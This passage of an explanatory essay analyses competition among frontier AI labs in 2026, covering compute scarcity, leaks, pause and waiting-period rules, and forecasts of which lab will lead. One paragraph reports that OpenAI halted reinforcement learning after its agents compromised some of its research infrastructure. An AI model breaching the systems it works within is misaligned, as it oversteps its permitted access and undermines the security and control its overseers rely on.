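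OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of this shortage. On August 7, 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week researchers used 59% less compute on reinforcement learning for models of that class. Compute for other models rose by about 85% of the amount Astra had lost. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run when chips became free.

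Agents use a lot of compute themselves. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent compute a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but a start-up paying list prices might spend as much on each researcher's agents as on the researcher's salary.

Scarce compute makes it harder for a small lab to benefit from AI research, but it might help whichever lab has the most chips. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI systems design their own successors and progress depends almost entirely on compute and how efficiently they use it. The two loops would then become one, because more chips would directly mean more research. A lab with a large and growing compute advantage would then be more likely to gain a permanent lead than it is now.

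Results also leak to rivals through papers, staff who change jobs and the outputs of released models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy may slow copying, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how strong Anthropic's research loop is.

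As models do more of the research, some ideas might spread between labs without any leak. OpenAI's staff looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If two labs have equally good models and ask them similar questions, they may well get similar ideas.

### Pauses and waiting periods

A pause can shrink a lead, freeze it or have no lasting effect, depending on who stops and when. Suppose again that the leader is three months ahead, that both labs progress at the same speed, and that they don't copy each other:

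| Rule | Leader's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the leader stops, for two months | One month |
| Both labs stop on the same day for two months | Three months |
| Neither lab may pass a set capability until six months after the leader reaches it | None |
| Each lab waits two months when it reaches a set capability | Three months |

A waiting period for each lab leaves the gap between them unchanged only if every lab obeys it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and has to wait two months. The follower gets within a month of the leader, then has to wait in turn, which restores the gap. If the rule doesn't apply to the follower, for example because it is in another country, the leader permanently loses two months of its lead.

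Anthropic also argues that a pause by a single lab would change which lab is in front without giving society much more time, and that whoever continued could "inherit the lead". It expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

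A lab can pause briefly and still take first place, as OpenAI did in 2026. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents compromised some of its research infrastructure. It then announced GPT-6 Astra in early September and took the lead on the ECI. OpenAI's use of compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply during the disruption, so the model might have come out sooner otherwise.

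A lab that withholds a finished model but keeps using it internally loses revenue and its public ranking, but its research can continue at full speed. A rule that delayed only public releases could lengthen the leader's head start, because rivals would have to wait longer to use the model or learn from its answers. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover the lab's own use of the model.

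### Forecasts of who will lead

At the start of 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year. It ranked five labs on model quality, data, compute, talent and use of AI in research. Google had the best average rank, and Anthropic came last for both data and compute. FutureSearch still picked Anthropic because it expected the lab with the best research loop to win.

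That forecast was partly right. Anthropic took the lead in revenue and was roughly level with OpenAI in capability by November. According to the forecast, the research loop would be "decisive" if it sped up work as much as Anthropic believed, but OpenAI kept up with a similar loop of its own.

In spring 2026, Newman forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep overtaking each other while everyone else struggled to catch up. He expected one or both to stay ahead for at least the next few years, because both had momentum with investors, customers and staff. He listed several events that could change this. Robots that automated physical work might shift the advantage to China, which makes most of their parts. Fully automated AI research would have unpredictable results. A ban on data centres in the United States or a conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, could interrupt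 the supply of compute.

Epoch AI's May 2026 forecast also favours OpenAI and Anthropic as a pair. Epoch expects the two companies to take a growing share of the world's compute for a few years. After that, their growth would have to slow unless the whole industry grew faster. Slower growth might give rivals time to catch up, or rivals might be left permanently short of chips.

These forecasts support a lasting lead for a small group of labs more than for any one lab. Researchers could check whether one lab was pulling away by tracking how many months the second-best lab takes to match each of the leader's models. If that time grew over several releases while both labs had plenty of money, the leader would have an advantage that its rival wasn't getting. A growing gap in the models' scores wouldn't be enough evidence, because it could mean that both labs were improving faster.
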